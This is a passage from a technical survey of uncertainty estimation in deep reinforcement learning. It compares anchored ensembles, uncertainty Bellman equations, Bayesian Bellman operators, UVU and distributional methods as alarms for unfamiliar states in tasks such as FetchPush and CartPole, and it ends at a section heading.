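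An alarm that went off whenever the agent had no clearly preferred move would treat the second and third rows almost alike, so it would keep stopping the arm after successful pushes. It would also miss the last row, where the agent clearly prefers one move but the outcome of that move is very uncertain. An alarm based on width would flag both unfamiliar scenes and neither familiar one.

Overlap also depends on how far away success is. The arm can undo most wrong moves on FetchPush, so a wrong move typically delays success by about two steps. This delay lowers the value by about 1.6 if success is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.9 if it is 40 steps away. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, the chance of picking the better action falls from 99 to 89 per cent, even though the agent is no less certain of its values.

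Fitting a separate normal distribution to each action's values can also exaggerate the agent's indecision. Suppose five networks estimate the value of moving left at −5, −30, −18, −41 and −11, and each estimates the value of moving right to be 2 points lower. The fitted distributions each have a standard deviation of about 14.5 and overlap almost completely, so Thompson sampling chooses left only 54 per cent of the time. If the agent instead picked one network at random and took the action it rated higher, it would always go left.

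The even odds in the rare pole state may therefore come from the broad distributions alone, so they don't show that the networks disagreed about which way to push. The same is true of the overlap in the third FetchPush scene. The spread of the values is still the safer measure for an alarm, because networks can agree on the best move even when every move is likely to fail.

### How much the scenes prove

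In the plots, the distributions were narrow when the box had reached the goal, even though no action stands out in that state. The lack of a standout action therefore does not by itself explain the agent's uncertainty about an unfamiliar goal.

Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. If two scenes had the same true width and their five-network estimates were independent, the second scene's standard deviation would still be at least three times the first's about 3 per cent of the time. All four distributions were broad, but this adds little evidence against chance because the same five networks produced them all.

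A greater concern is that Pearce and colleagues chose the scenes to illustrate the method, and a few well-chosen scenes can make almost any detector look good. They don't report a detection rate (the share of unfamiliar goals that produced broad distributions) or a false alarm rate (the share of familiar goals that did). They also don't report whether the arm failed to reach the unfamiliar goal.

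The researchers also did not compare the anchored ensemble with an unanchored one on this task, so ordinary networks might have produced the same three plots. The paper does make this comparison for images. The researchers trained networks on eight of the ten classes in Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and tested them on images from outside those classes. The table shows how often ensembles of five networks assigned a probability of at least 90 per cent to one class, averaged over five runs. Lower figures are better on unfamiliar images.

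| Test images | No penalty | Weight decay | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar clothing | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| The two classes left out (trousers and sneakers) | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| Photographs and handwritten digits | 20.3% | 9.4% | 5.3% |

Anchoring clearly helped with images that look nothing like clothing. On the two clothing classes left out of training, the difference between anchoring and weight decay was within the variation across runs. A goal just outside the training range is more like a missing clothing class than an image unrelated to clothing, so anchoring may make little difference for such goals. The image networks also learned from fixed labels, whereas an agent's targets change as it learns.

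*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) attributes the poor performance of several other Bayesian methods in deep Q-learning, including Monte Carlo dropout, partly to these changing targets and partly to a loss of variance in regions without data. It doesn't include anchored ensembles among those methods, but its explanation is a reason to measure width in unfamiliar states instead of assuming it will be large. Work on ensembles has continued, though often for a different purpose. For example, *Bayesian Ensembles for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2025) provides code for experiments on more efficient exploration.

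### What the inputs leave out

Pearce and colleagues preprocessed the inputs so that the networks directly received the box's position relative to the gripper and the goal's position relative to the box. They don't specify whether these coordinates replaced the standard observations or were added to them.

If relative coordinates were the only inputs, the networks could not detect a change in absolute position. Moving the gripper, box and goal together to another part of the table would leave those coordinates the same, so every network would return the same values, whatever its anchor, and the width of the distribution would not change. In the middle of the table this is an advantage, because pushing works the same way throughout that area and the agent doesn't have to relearn it for each spot. But near the limit of the arm's reach, the agent could give a narrow distribution for a push that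 the arm can't complete.

Relative coordinates can also make an ordinary-looking goal unfamiliar. Every training episode began with the goal at the same distance from the box, so a goal twice as far away could be new to the networks even in the middle of the table. The "peculiar" goal may therefore have been unfamiliar because of its distance from the box, its height or some other property, and an ensemble that reacts to one of these won't necessarily react to the others.

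### A test of detection

A proper test needs goals deliberately left out of the agent's training, which standard benchmarks rarely include. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021), which also uses FetchPush, points out that most research on deep goal-conditioned agents trains and evaluates them on the same set of goals.

The simplified task makes it easy to reserve some goals for testing. An experimenter could train the agent on goals in three quarters of the circle around the box and test it on the remaining quarter. This would be a mild change from training, while goals at three times the usual distance would be a drastic one. A clumsy push during training can move the box so that its goal lies in one of the reserved directions, so the experimenter should check the replay buffer and drop any test goal that resembles something in it.

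The experimenter should define width before the test, for example as the standard deviation averaged over the four actions, and then compute it at the start of perhaps 1,000 new episodes with familiar goals and 1,000 with reserved ones. A suitable summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has a greater width than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Comparing cases with similar mean values would help show whether the width reflects unfamiliarity or only the distance to the goal.

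Testing one ensemble on thousands of goals would still test only five anchors. A better design would train ten anchored ensembles from scratch, along with ten that have no penalty and ten that use weight decay. The 150 networks would be small, with six inputs, four outputs and about 3,100 parameters each. Most of the computation would go into simulating 1.2 million training episodes. The comparison should also include a detector that needs much less computation and measures the distance from a new goal to the nearest one in the buffer. If this detector did equally well, an ensemble would be hard to justify for detecting new goals.

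Each test episode should then run to the end to record whether the box reached the goal. A detector that mostly flags goals the arm can reach would have a high AUROC but would keep interrupting episodes that would have succeeded. A final set of episodes could move entire familiar scenes across the table. If the networks receive only relative coordinates, the AUROC for these scenes should be 0.5, apart from sampling error, even where the arm can no longer reach the box.

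## How uncertainty travels through learned value targets

The theory of anchored ensembles assumes ordinary regression, where every training target is a measured answer plus noise. A bootstrapped target includes the network's own estimate, which may be little more than a guess. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) therefore traces uncertainty about a learned value both to uncertainty in the targets and to whether the network trained on the state at all. Even an agent with a perfect model of the environment can have this uncertainty, because the uncertainty comes from the data its value network trained on.

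For example, a FetchPush step might have a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.98. Two networks value the next state at −10 and −30, perhaps because the box is sliding into a corner the agent has rarely visited. The table shows three ways to build the networks' targets.

| Estimate used for the next state | Target for first network | Target for second network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
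| Each network's own | −10.8 | −30.4 | 19.6 |
| The mean of the two | −20.6 | −20.6 | 0 |
| The lower of the two | −30.4 | −30.4 | 0 |

When the two networks have separate targets, their value estimates differ almost as much for the present action as for the next state. If they share a target instead, enough training shrinks the difference for the present action to zero, even though the agent has learned nothing about the corner.

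Separate targets also carry the disagreement further back, and it shrinks by only 2 per cent per step. Ten steps before the corner, about 16 of the original 20 points remain. An alarm could therefore go off while the box is still in a familiar area, provided the agent's policy is taking it towards the corner. With shared targets, the networks may still disagree in the corner, where they have had little training, but the alarm would not go off until the box got there.

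Bootstrapping can also magnify a small disagreement. Suppose the box lies out of the arm's reach, so that every step leads back to the same scene and the correct value is −50. Suppose also that anchoring pulls each network's output 1 per cent of the way from its target to its anchor value a. If the target were the known answer, as in regression, the output would be −49.5 + 0.01a. With a bootstrapped target the pull applies again at every update, and the output settles where

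$$Q = 0.99\,(-1 + 0.98\,Q) + 0.01\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q \approx -33.2 + 0.34\,a$$

A third of the anchors' spread now remains instead of a hundredth, and the mean is wrong by 17 points. The anchors' pull weakens as data accumulate, but a width worked out for regression can't be used for action values.

### Shared and independent targets

Many standard agents are designed to train their critics on a shared target. Q-learning tends to overestimate values, because taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high. A common remedy in continuous control is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in both targets. The shared target removes much of the disagreement between the critics that could be used to flag unfamiliar states, which limits their use as a ready-made ensemble.

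*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies the effect of sharing targets in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. As a safeguard, offline agents often use a pessimistic value, such as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. The paper compares training each network on its own targets and subtracting the standard deviation afterwards with training all the networks on one target that is already pessimistic.

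They analysed both versions for networks of unlimited width, whose training has an exact mathematical description. With independent targets, each network's errors travel back along the path before the standard deviation is computed. With shared targets, the standard deviation is computed first and then travels back. Computing it first can turn pessimism into optimism, because a network sometimes extrapolates in the wrong direction.

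An invented example shows how. Let γ be 0.5, and suppose that whenever the target for action B rises by 1, the network's value for action A falls by 1.5. The value of the state after B has a standard deviation of 3, and A's own value has a standard deviation of 1. A shared pessimistic target lowers B's target by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which raises A's value by 2.25. Subtracting A's own standard deviation still leaves its value 1.25 too high. With independent targets, the two errors combine inside each network before the spread is measured. If the errors are unrelated, A's value has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.25²), or about 2.5, and subtracting that can only lower the value.

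Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear models to check that the shared-target method can give an action a bonus instead of a penalty. After they discarded the runs in which learning might diverge, this happened for at least one action in 221 runs. They built these problems to expose the flaw, so the count does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

Their benchmark results are more informative. In the antmaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze using only recordings of other journeys, and gets a reward only near the destination. The table gives scores for ensembles with independent targets and for the best earlier method.

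| Maze and dataset | Best earlier method | 4 networks | 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The researchers report that ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the antmaze tasks, whether they had 4 networks or 64, and whether the target was the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. The code for the independent and shared versions differed by two lines. On easier walking and running tasks, four networks sharing the minimum did as well as four independent ones, but with 64 networks the shared-minimum version got much worse in 7 of 12 settings.

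This is strong evidence that sharing targets damages the uncertainty estimate, at least for choosing actions. The evidence is weaker for alarms, because the researchers measured reward and not whether the width singled out unfamiliar states. The winning agents also subtracted four or eight standard deviations instead of one, with the number tuned for each task. Needing a multiple of eight would be surprising if the width were a calibrated measure of error. In seven of the eight results above, the winning agents also used an extra training term that favoured actions found in the data.

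### Passing on a whole distribution

Instead of using separate targets, an agent can carry uncertainty from the next state back to the present one by propagating whole value distributions. *Bayesian Q-Learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) extended Q-learning with this older approach to guide exploration. The agent maintains a probability distribution over each action value and uses these distributions to estimate the value of information, meaning how much its future decisions would improve if it tried an action and learned from the result. It weighs that benefit against the reward it could get by acting on what it already knows. The estimate is short-sighted because computing the full value of information would mean planning through everything the agent might later learn. Dearden and colleagues also analysed the method's convergence and reported substantial improvements in experiments.

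Updating from an uncertain next value means averaging over all the values it might have. van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, write this step in a general form that covers several later algorithms:

$$p(Q \mid D) = \int p(Q \mid D, q')\; p_{\text{target}}(q')\, dq'$$

Here D is the data and q′ is a possible set of values for the target. The agent computes a distribution over Q for each q′, then averages these distributions, weighted by the probability of each q′. Suppose the next state's value has a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 10. Applying the discount and adding the reward gives a mean of −20.6 and a standard deviation of 9.8. If uncertainty about the present step adds an independent standard deviation of 2, the total is √(9.8² + 2²), or about 10. An ensemble approximates the integral when each network has its own target network, because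 each target network then represents one possible q′. Giving every network the same target replaces the integral with a single value of q′.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

It is also possible to skip the distribution and learn its variance directly. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a counterpart of the Bellman equation for uncertainty. For a fixed policy π, and with the discount factor they used in their experiments, the equation is

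$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s',a')$$

The local uncertainty ν measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about this step's reward and next state, and P̄ is the agent's average estimate of the transition probabilities. The discount factor γ is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the solution u is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the action value, so u can overstate the true epistemic uncertainty.

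The equation adds variances, whereas many earlier exploration methods added a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at each step. The difference is large over long horizons. If every step of a very long FetchPush episode contributed the same independent local uncertainty, with standard deviation σ, the variances would add up to σ²/(1 − 0.98²), or about 25σ², giving the action value a standard deviation of about 5σ. Adding the discounted standard deviations instead gives 50σ, which is ten times too large. An alarm based on that sum would flag states far from the goal even if they were familiar.

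The bound depends on two assumptions. Mean rewards must lie within known limits, which is true of FetchPush, and the agent must never revisit a state within an episode. The second assumption is a problem when the arm can't reach the box, because the scene then barely changes from step to step. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the reward in that scene has a standard deviation of σ. The same unknown reward counts at every step, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the true standard deviation of the value is 50σ. The equation gives 5σ, so what should be an upper bound is a tenth of the true standard deviation. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that any task of limited length can meet the condition if each time step counts as a separate state, but this helps only if the agent also learns about each time step separately.

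Even where the assumptions hold, the bound can be very loose. When the agent counts its visits n to each state and action, the bound on local uncertainty contains the term Q²max|S|/n, where Qmax is the largest possible size of a value and |S| is the number of possible next states. With values of up to 50 and two possible next states, this term is 5,000/n, so the agent would need 5,000 visits to one state-action pair to bring its local standard deviation down to 1. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that the exact bound is too loose in most cases and that users choose the scale by trial instead. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) replaces the inequality with an equation that the posterior variance satisfies exactly, under its own assumptions. The local term in this equation is never larger than that of an earlier upper bound.

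For deep networks, O'Donoghue and colleagues treated the last layer as a linear model on learned features φ(s) and estimated local uncertainty from how unusual a state's features were compared with those already seen. A second output of the same network learned u. They acknowledged that this version breaks several of the theorem's assumptions and called it a heuristic. It still beat ε-greedy exploration on 51 of 57 Atari games and slowed training by only about 10 per cent.

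Relying on learned features suits exploration better than it suits an alarm for unfamiliar states. The researchers saw it as an advantage that changes irrelevant to the task, such as a new background, don't affect the features. But if training never made the features respond to the target's height, the last layer will receive much the same input when the target is raised, and u will stay small.

### What the posterior is about

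All these methods describe their result as uncertainty about the action value. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, object that bootstrapping changes the subject. Bayesian regression needs noisy samples of the quantity it is estimating, which here would be the true action value. A bootstrapped target is a noisy sample of something else:

$$\mathcal{B}[\hat Q](s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, \hat Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

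A learned value target is the result of applying the Bellman operator, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, to whichever network Q̂ supplied the value estimate. If Q̂ changes, the same recorded transitions produce different training data. Fellows and colleagues conclude that the posterior is over Bellman operators, not value functions.

In the earlier example, suppose the next state is really worth −10, but the target network values it at −30. As the agent repeats the step, its posterior for the current action's value narrows around −30.4, although the correct value is −10.8. Fellows and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates on the output of the Bellman operator applied to Q̂, or on the closest function the network can represent, even if Q̂ is wrong. Their method therefore searches for a Q̂ that matches the posterior's average prediction when Q̂ is also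 used to compute the targets. They prove that this solution agrees with the one ordinary reinforcement learning would reach.

A narrow distribution of value estimates may show only that the networks have fitted their targets. Its width leaves out all uncertainty about future returns if the targets came from one shared network. If each network had its own target network, the width includes that uncertainty, but only to the extent that the target networks differ in states they were not trained on. The width therefore depends heavily on the method used to keep the networks different in those states, such as anchors or randomised priors.

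Van der Vaart and colleagues accept that the usual procedure lacks a justification, but they defend it in a different way. The algorithms they studied alternate between inferring a distribution of values from the current targets and copying that distribution into the targets. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that this cycle will converge, but the researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, it reaches the same final distribution from any starting point. For a fixed policy, the mean of that distribution is the value that ordinary learning would find. They call the result "posterior-like", which is fair because a unique end point isn't necessarily the correct posterior.

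The proof also shows that, in the worst case, each cycle removes only a fraction 1 − γ of the remaining error. In the FetchPush experiment by Pearce and colleagues, the target networks changed only about 80 times. In a scene that keeps leading back to itself, 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 per cent, of the starting error would remain even if the networks fitted every target perfectly. A hopeless scene that began with a value of zero would have reached about −40 instead of −50. Some of the width in such scenes could therefore be left over from the start of training.

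The theorem assumes that the error added in each cycle is independent of the target values. Networks with fixed anchors violate this assumption, because each network's anchor pushes its values in the same direction every time, as in the out-of-reach example above. There is also evidence against the more common assumption that the differences between predictions and targets are normally distributed. Van der Vaart's dissertation, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports statistical tests that rejected the standard assumptions about the likelihood on every benchmark he tried.

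The width can still reflect how often the agent has visited a state when the theory doesn't strictly apply. Van der Vaart trained an ensemble of ten networks on Deep Sea, a grid task designed to test exploration, and plotted the standard deviation of its values beside each square's visit count. The standard deviation stayed high in squares the agent hadn't visited. His method corrected the ensemble each time its targets changed. An otherwise identical agent that copied its parameters into the targets still found the reward, but later on average and less reliably. The grid is far simpler than a pushing task, but the result is direct evidence that bootstrapping doesn't necessarily destroy the uncertainty signal.

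### One network instead of an ensemble

Training independent networks with independent targets takes a lot of computation. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three less demanding kinds of ensemble from image recognition and similar fields, including one whose members share most of their layers, and found that all three failed on the antmaze tasks for most settings. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) avoids the ensemble by giving a single agent an approximate posterior over all its parameters, and keeps uncertainty about the mean return separate from the spread of the returns.

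*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, UVU, which builds on an older method called random network distillation. The older method uses two networks. One has fixed random parameters, and the other learns to copy its output on the training data. The copying error is small on familiar inputs and usually larger on new ones. But the error depends only on the current input, so a familiar state that leads to unfamiliar ones still gets a small error.

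UVU makes the copying problem into a value-learning problem. From the fixed random network g, it computes an artificial reward for every recorded step:

$$r_g = g(s,a,z) - \gamma\, g(s',a',z)$$

Here z identifies the policy or goal, and a′ is the action that policy would take next. The reward r_g is defined so that g is a correct value function for it. A second network, u, learns from r_g using ordinary bootstrapped targets, never directly from g's outputs. The uncertainty is the squared difference between u and g.

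Suppose g gives 5 for the present action and 3 for the next one. With γ = 0.98, the artificial reward is 5 − 2.94 = 2.06. If u has correctly learned the 3, its target for the present action is 2.06 + 2.94 = 5, which matches g. If the data contain nothing about the next action and u happens to output −4 for it, the target is 2.06 − 3.92 = −1.86. The error of 7 at the next step becomes an error of 6.86 at this one, just as disagreement travels back through an ensemble with separate targets.

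Zanger and colleagues prove that, for networks of unlimited width, half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently initialised value networks, and a version of UVU with M outputs is statistically as good as an ensemble of M + 1 networks. For a fixed policy, the ensemble's variance in this idealised case depends on which steps the data cover and where those steps lead, but not on the task's rewards, which don't appear in the formula.

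The experiment is similar to using uncertainty as an alarm. An agent in a grid world had to walk to a door of a given colour. It learned offline from data collected with a policy that was expert in most cases but failed systematically in others, for example whenever the door was in the north wall. At the start of each test episode, the agent could reject a fixed number of door colours and then had to attempt one of the rest. With a good uncertainty estimate, the agent should reject the tasks for which the data contain no successful route. The table gives the average return for three maximum grid sizes.

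| Method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 on small grids and scored slightly higher on large ones, though at size 10 the confidence intervals overlap. The ensembles used randomised priors, so they weren't a weak version of the method. Random network distillation did worse than rejecting tasks at random, although a version with an added prior reached 5.64 on the largest grids. The ensemble of three scored far below the ensemble of 15 at every size, so the five networks in the FetchPush experiment may have been too few to rank goals reliably.

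The agent had to reject the same number of tasks every time, so it only needed to rank them, not decide whether any was unfamiliar enough to refuse. Most combinations of task and grid also appeared in its data, but the data lacked a good way to complete some of them. A FetchPush goal outside the training range is a different test, because z itself would be new to both networks. UVU's outputs share their hidden layers, and this kind of saving failed in the antmaze experiments, but neither study tested its method on the other's task.

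## Telling chance from ignorance in a wide distribution

In the ensembles described so far, each network outputs one number per action, so all the width comes from disagreement between networks. Distributional reinforcement learning instead trains a single network to output a distribution of returns. The width of that distribution should reflect how much the return varies by chance, so it can be large even in a situation the agent knows well.

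### Learning the spread of returns

Distributional methods replace the action value Q with a random return Z, whose average is Q. The random return obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

The letter D means the two sides have the same distribution. Each training update takes the distribution predicted for the next state, multiplies its values by γ, adds the reward, and moves the current prediction towards the result.

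A network has to describe the distribution with a limited set of numbers. Most methods either assign probabilities to fixed bins or estimate a fixed number of quantiles (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Value Flows*). QR-DQN, a distributional form of deep Q-learning, estimates quantiles. To learn the 90 per cent quantile, it penalises guesses that are too low nine times as heavily as guesses that are too high by the same amount. The guess therefore settles at the value that 90 per cent of returns fall below.

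Suppose part of the FetchPush table is sticky and the box gets stuck on half of all pushes across it. A clean push returns −5 and a stuck one −25. After 10,000 such pushes, a well-trained network should still predict returns with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm based on this standard deviation would go off every time the box approached the sticky patch, although the patch is familiar to the agent.

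A lack of data doesn't reliably widen the distribution either, but it does make the width erratic. *ADDQ* (2025) analyses a simple problem in which an agent stores a distribution of returns for each action. The variance of the stored distribution is correct on average however few samples the agent has, but its typical error is about 63 per cent of the true variance with five samples, compared with 6 per cent after 500. The paper uses this variance to correct overestimated action values. The variance reflects both chance and ignorance, but this does no harm there because both cause overestimation.

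The width of the distribution that a neural network predicts in an unfamiliar state depends on how the network extrapolates. In the bachelor's thesis *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) tested whether this width could still flag unfamiliar states. Stan trained one QR-DQN agent to balance a pole of length 0.5 in a deterministic simulation, then changed the pole's length. The table gives the average distance between the 25 and 75 per cent quantiles over the second half of each episode.

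| Pole length | Average width |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 |
| 0.45 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.185 |
| 0.55 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 2.180 |
| 2 | 2.637 |
| 3 | 2.195 |
| 10 | 1.449 |
| 20 | 1.034 |

Doubling the pole's length made the distribution almost 12 times as wide. But the distribution was narrower for a pole of length 20 than for one of length 1, so its width didn't measure how much the physics had changed. The thesis also leaves open how to set an alarm when the environment is random, since randomness would widen the distribution even without a change.

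### Splitting the variance

An ensemble of return distributions can separate the two sources. If network j predicts a return Z_j with mean μ_j, and μ̄ is the average of the M means, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{Var}(Z_j)}_{\text{within networks}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\mu_j - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between networks}}$$

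The variance within networks represents chance, and the variance between their means represents ignorance.

On the sticky patch, two well-trained networks each give equal probability to −5 and −25. Each distribution has a mean of −15 and a variance of 100, so the variance within networks is 100 and the variance between them is zero. If the box is instead in a corner the agent has never visited, one network might predict −5 with certainty and the other −25 with certainty. The variance within networks is then zero, but each mean is 10 away from their average, so the variance between them is 100. Pooling the two networks' predictions gives the same distribution in both cases, so an alarm can distinguish the cases only if it keeps the predictions separate.

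Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the same total differently, by comparing the networks one quantile at a time. If y_i(θ) is quantile i from a network with parameters θ, their definitions are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)$$

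The epistemic part is the networks' disagreement about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance of the distribution obtained by averaging the networks' distributions quantile by quantile. The two ways of splitting the variance agree in the cases above but differ when the networks predict the same mean with different amounts of chance, as in the last row of this table.

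| Predictions of the two networks | Within networks | Between means | Aleatoric (by quantile) | Epistemic (by quantile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: −5 or −25 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One: −5; the other: −25 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One: −15; the other: −5 or −25 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

When networks predict different amounts of chance, the difference reflects a kind of ignorance that only comparing their predictions quantile by quantile detects. The epistemic uncertainty measured this way is never smaller than the variance between the networks' means. This makes the quantile comparison more sensitive to unfamiliar states, but also to badly learned distributions in familiar ones.

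To save computation, Clements and colleagues estimate both parts from two networks, A and B:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big)$$

The covariance works because spread that comes from chance appears in both networks, while their separate errors cancel on average. In the unvisited corner, the epistemic estimate is ½ × 20² = 200, instead of the 100 in the table. The table's figure is correct if the two networks are the full range of possibilities, but the estimator is designed for two draws from a wider range. The variance of two draws around their own mean is, on average, only half the variance of that range, so the estimator doubles it.

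Two networks give a very noisy estimate in any one state. Clements and colleagues show that the noise shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, if the networks' outputs are uncorrelated. But in an unfamiliar state, a network may well place its whole distribution too high or too low, and extra quantiles then add no information. If that shift is normally distributed, the estimate's standard error is 141 per cent of the true variance, and the estimate is less than a tenth of the true value about a quarter of the time.

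The researchers drew the two networks with the anchoring method of Pearce and colleagues and trained both on the main network's targets. They acknowledge that the result covers only one step of uncertainty because the networks share targets.

A test of the split used a small grid with a cliff. A short route along the edge had an expected return of 4.8, but a random wind could blow the agent off the cliff. The safe route always returned 4. An agent that penalised the separated aleatoric estimate fell least often while learning. An otherwise identical agent that penalised the plain variance of the quantiles overestimated the risk, took longer to find the safe route and fell more often.

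### Larger ensembles of return distributions

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two networks with an ensemble of output heads on one shared network. Each head starts from different random parameters, trains on different batches and predicts a set of quantiles for every action. To explore, the agent adds a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation to each action's mean value and takes the action with the highest total.

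The method was tested on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The agent doesn't know which level it is in, so two states that look the same can have different values. This variation appears as chance in the return distributions. The method's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times QR-DQN's, and exploring with the total variance instead of its epistemic part did significantly worse at test time. This is good evidence that the split captures something useful, though the experiment measured reward rather than detection of unfamiliar states.

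Jiang and colleagues admit that their epistemic estimate is biased and may still include some uncertainty due to chance. This matters more for an alarm, where mistaking a familiar state for an unfamiliar one stops the arm, than for exploration, where it wastes a few steps.

Later papers use different formulas. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures ignorance as the average distance between pairs of return distributions, and also tries the variance of the networks' estimates of the worst outcomes. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on power grids, measures ignorance by comparing each network's distribution with the networks' quantile average, and chance by the average variance within networks. In the last row of the table above, these measures would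 give 25 for ignorance and 50 for chance, which add up to 75 although the total variance is 50. Both measures count disagreement about the distribution's shape, so they aren't shares of the total variance.

### Four methods in changed environments

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether epistemic uncertainty can flag changed environments. They added four methods to a deep Q-learning agent:

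- Monte Carlo dropout, with 80 runs through the same network for each estimate.
- An ensemble of 80 networks. Each predicts a mean and a spread, and the variance of the means measures ignorance.
- Deep kernel learning, which compresses the state into features and passes them to a Gaussian process. Its uncertainty rises towards a fixed maximum as the features move away from a set of learned reference points. The method doesn't separate chance from ignorance.
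- PostNet, an evidential network. It estimates how densely the training data cover a state's features and converts this density into a number of imaginary observations, n.

PostNet's final prediction is a weighted average of a vague prior and the network's own output. The prior counts as one observation and the network's output counts as n. With n = 99, the network's output gets 99 per cent of the weight, while with n = 0.01, the prior gets 99 per cent and the uncertainty is large.

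The agents learned three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). For a drastic change, the researchers replaced every observation with random noise unrelated to the agent's actions. For graded changes, they altered one part of the environment at a time:

| What changed | How |
|---|---|
| Observations | Multiplied by a random factor centred on 1 |
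| Actions | Random changes to the force in CartPole; random replacement of some actions in the other tasks |
| Physics | Random changes to parameters such as gravity, pole length or the mass of the arm's links |

They trained each agent with five random seeds, saved 20 versions during training and evaluated each over 10 episodes. They measured detection by the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty, with the original environment as the familiar case and pure noise as the unfamiliar one.

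In the paper's score curves, deep kernel learning and PostNet detected the noise very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Varying the ensemble's size from 10 to 80 networks made little difference. When the researchers distorted the observations, deep kernel learning and PostNet also consistently became more uncertain. Changed actions were the hardest case, and none of the methods has a theoretical guarantee for it.

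Stronger changes to observations or actions reduced every method's reward, but all four methods earned high rewards under changed physics when the agent chose its actions using draws from the epistemic distribution. Draws from the aleatoric distribution led to significantly lower rewards across the changed environments. These draws add randomness to the agent's choices even in situations it has practiced often.

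These results are a serious reason to doubt ensembles, since 80 networks should be more than enough to measure disagreement. However, the ensemble had neither anchors nor randomised priors, so the experiment doesn't show how an anchored ensemble would do. The tested ensemble's epistemic uncertainty also didn't fall during training, whereas PostNet's did. This may be partly because a successful CartPole episode has a value of about 87, so disagreement measured in points can grow as the agent learns that it will succeed.

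The noise test was also easy in some respects. CartPole episodes end when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees, and about 79 per cent of the random readings would put it beyond that angle, so a simple angle check would catch most of them. The theoretical guarantees for deep kernel learning and PostNet similarly concern inputs scaled up towards infinity, so they help little with a box 10 cm outside the training area.

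The detection test also did not require a method to be good at telling chance from ignorance. CartPole's physics are deterministic, so it had no well-practised but unpredictable states that could cause false alarms. Deep kernel learning did well without separating the two. A better test would add a sticky patch to the training environment and count how often each method flagged it.

### Coping with mild change and flagging severe change

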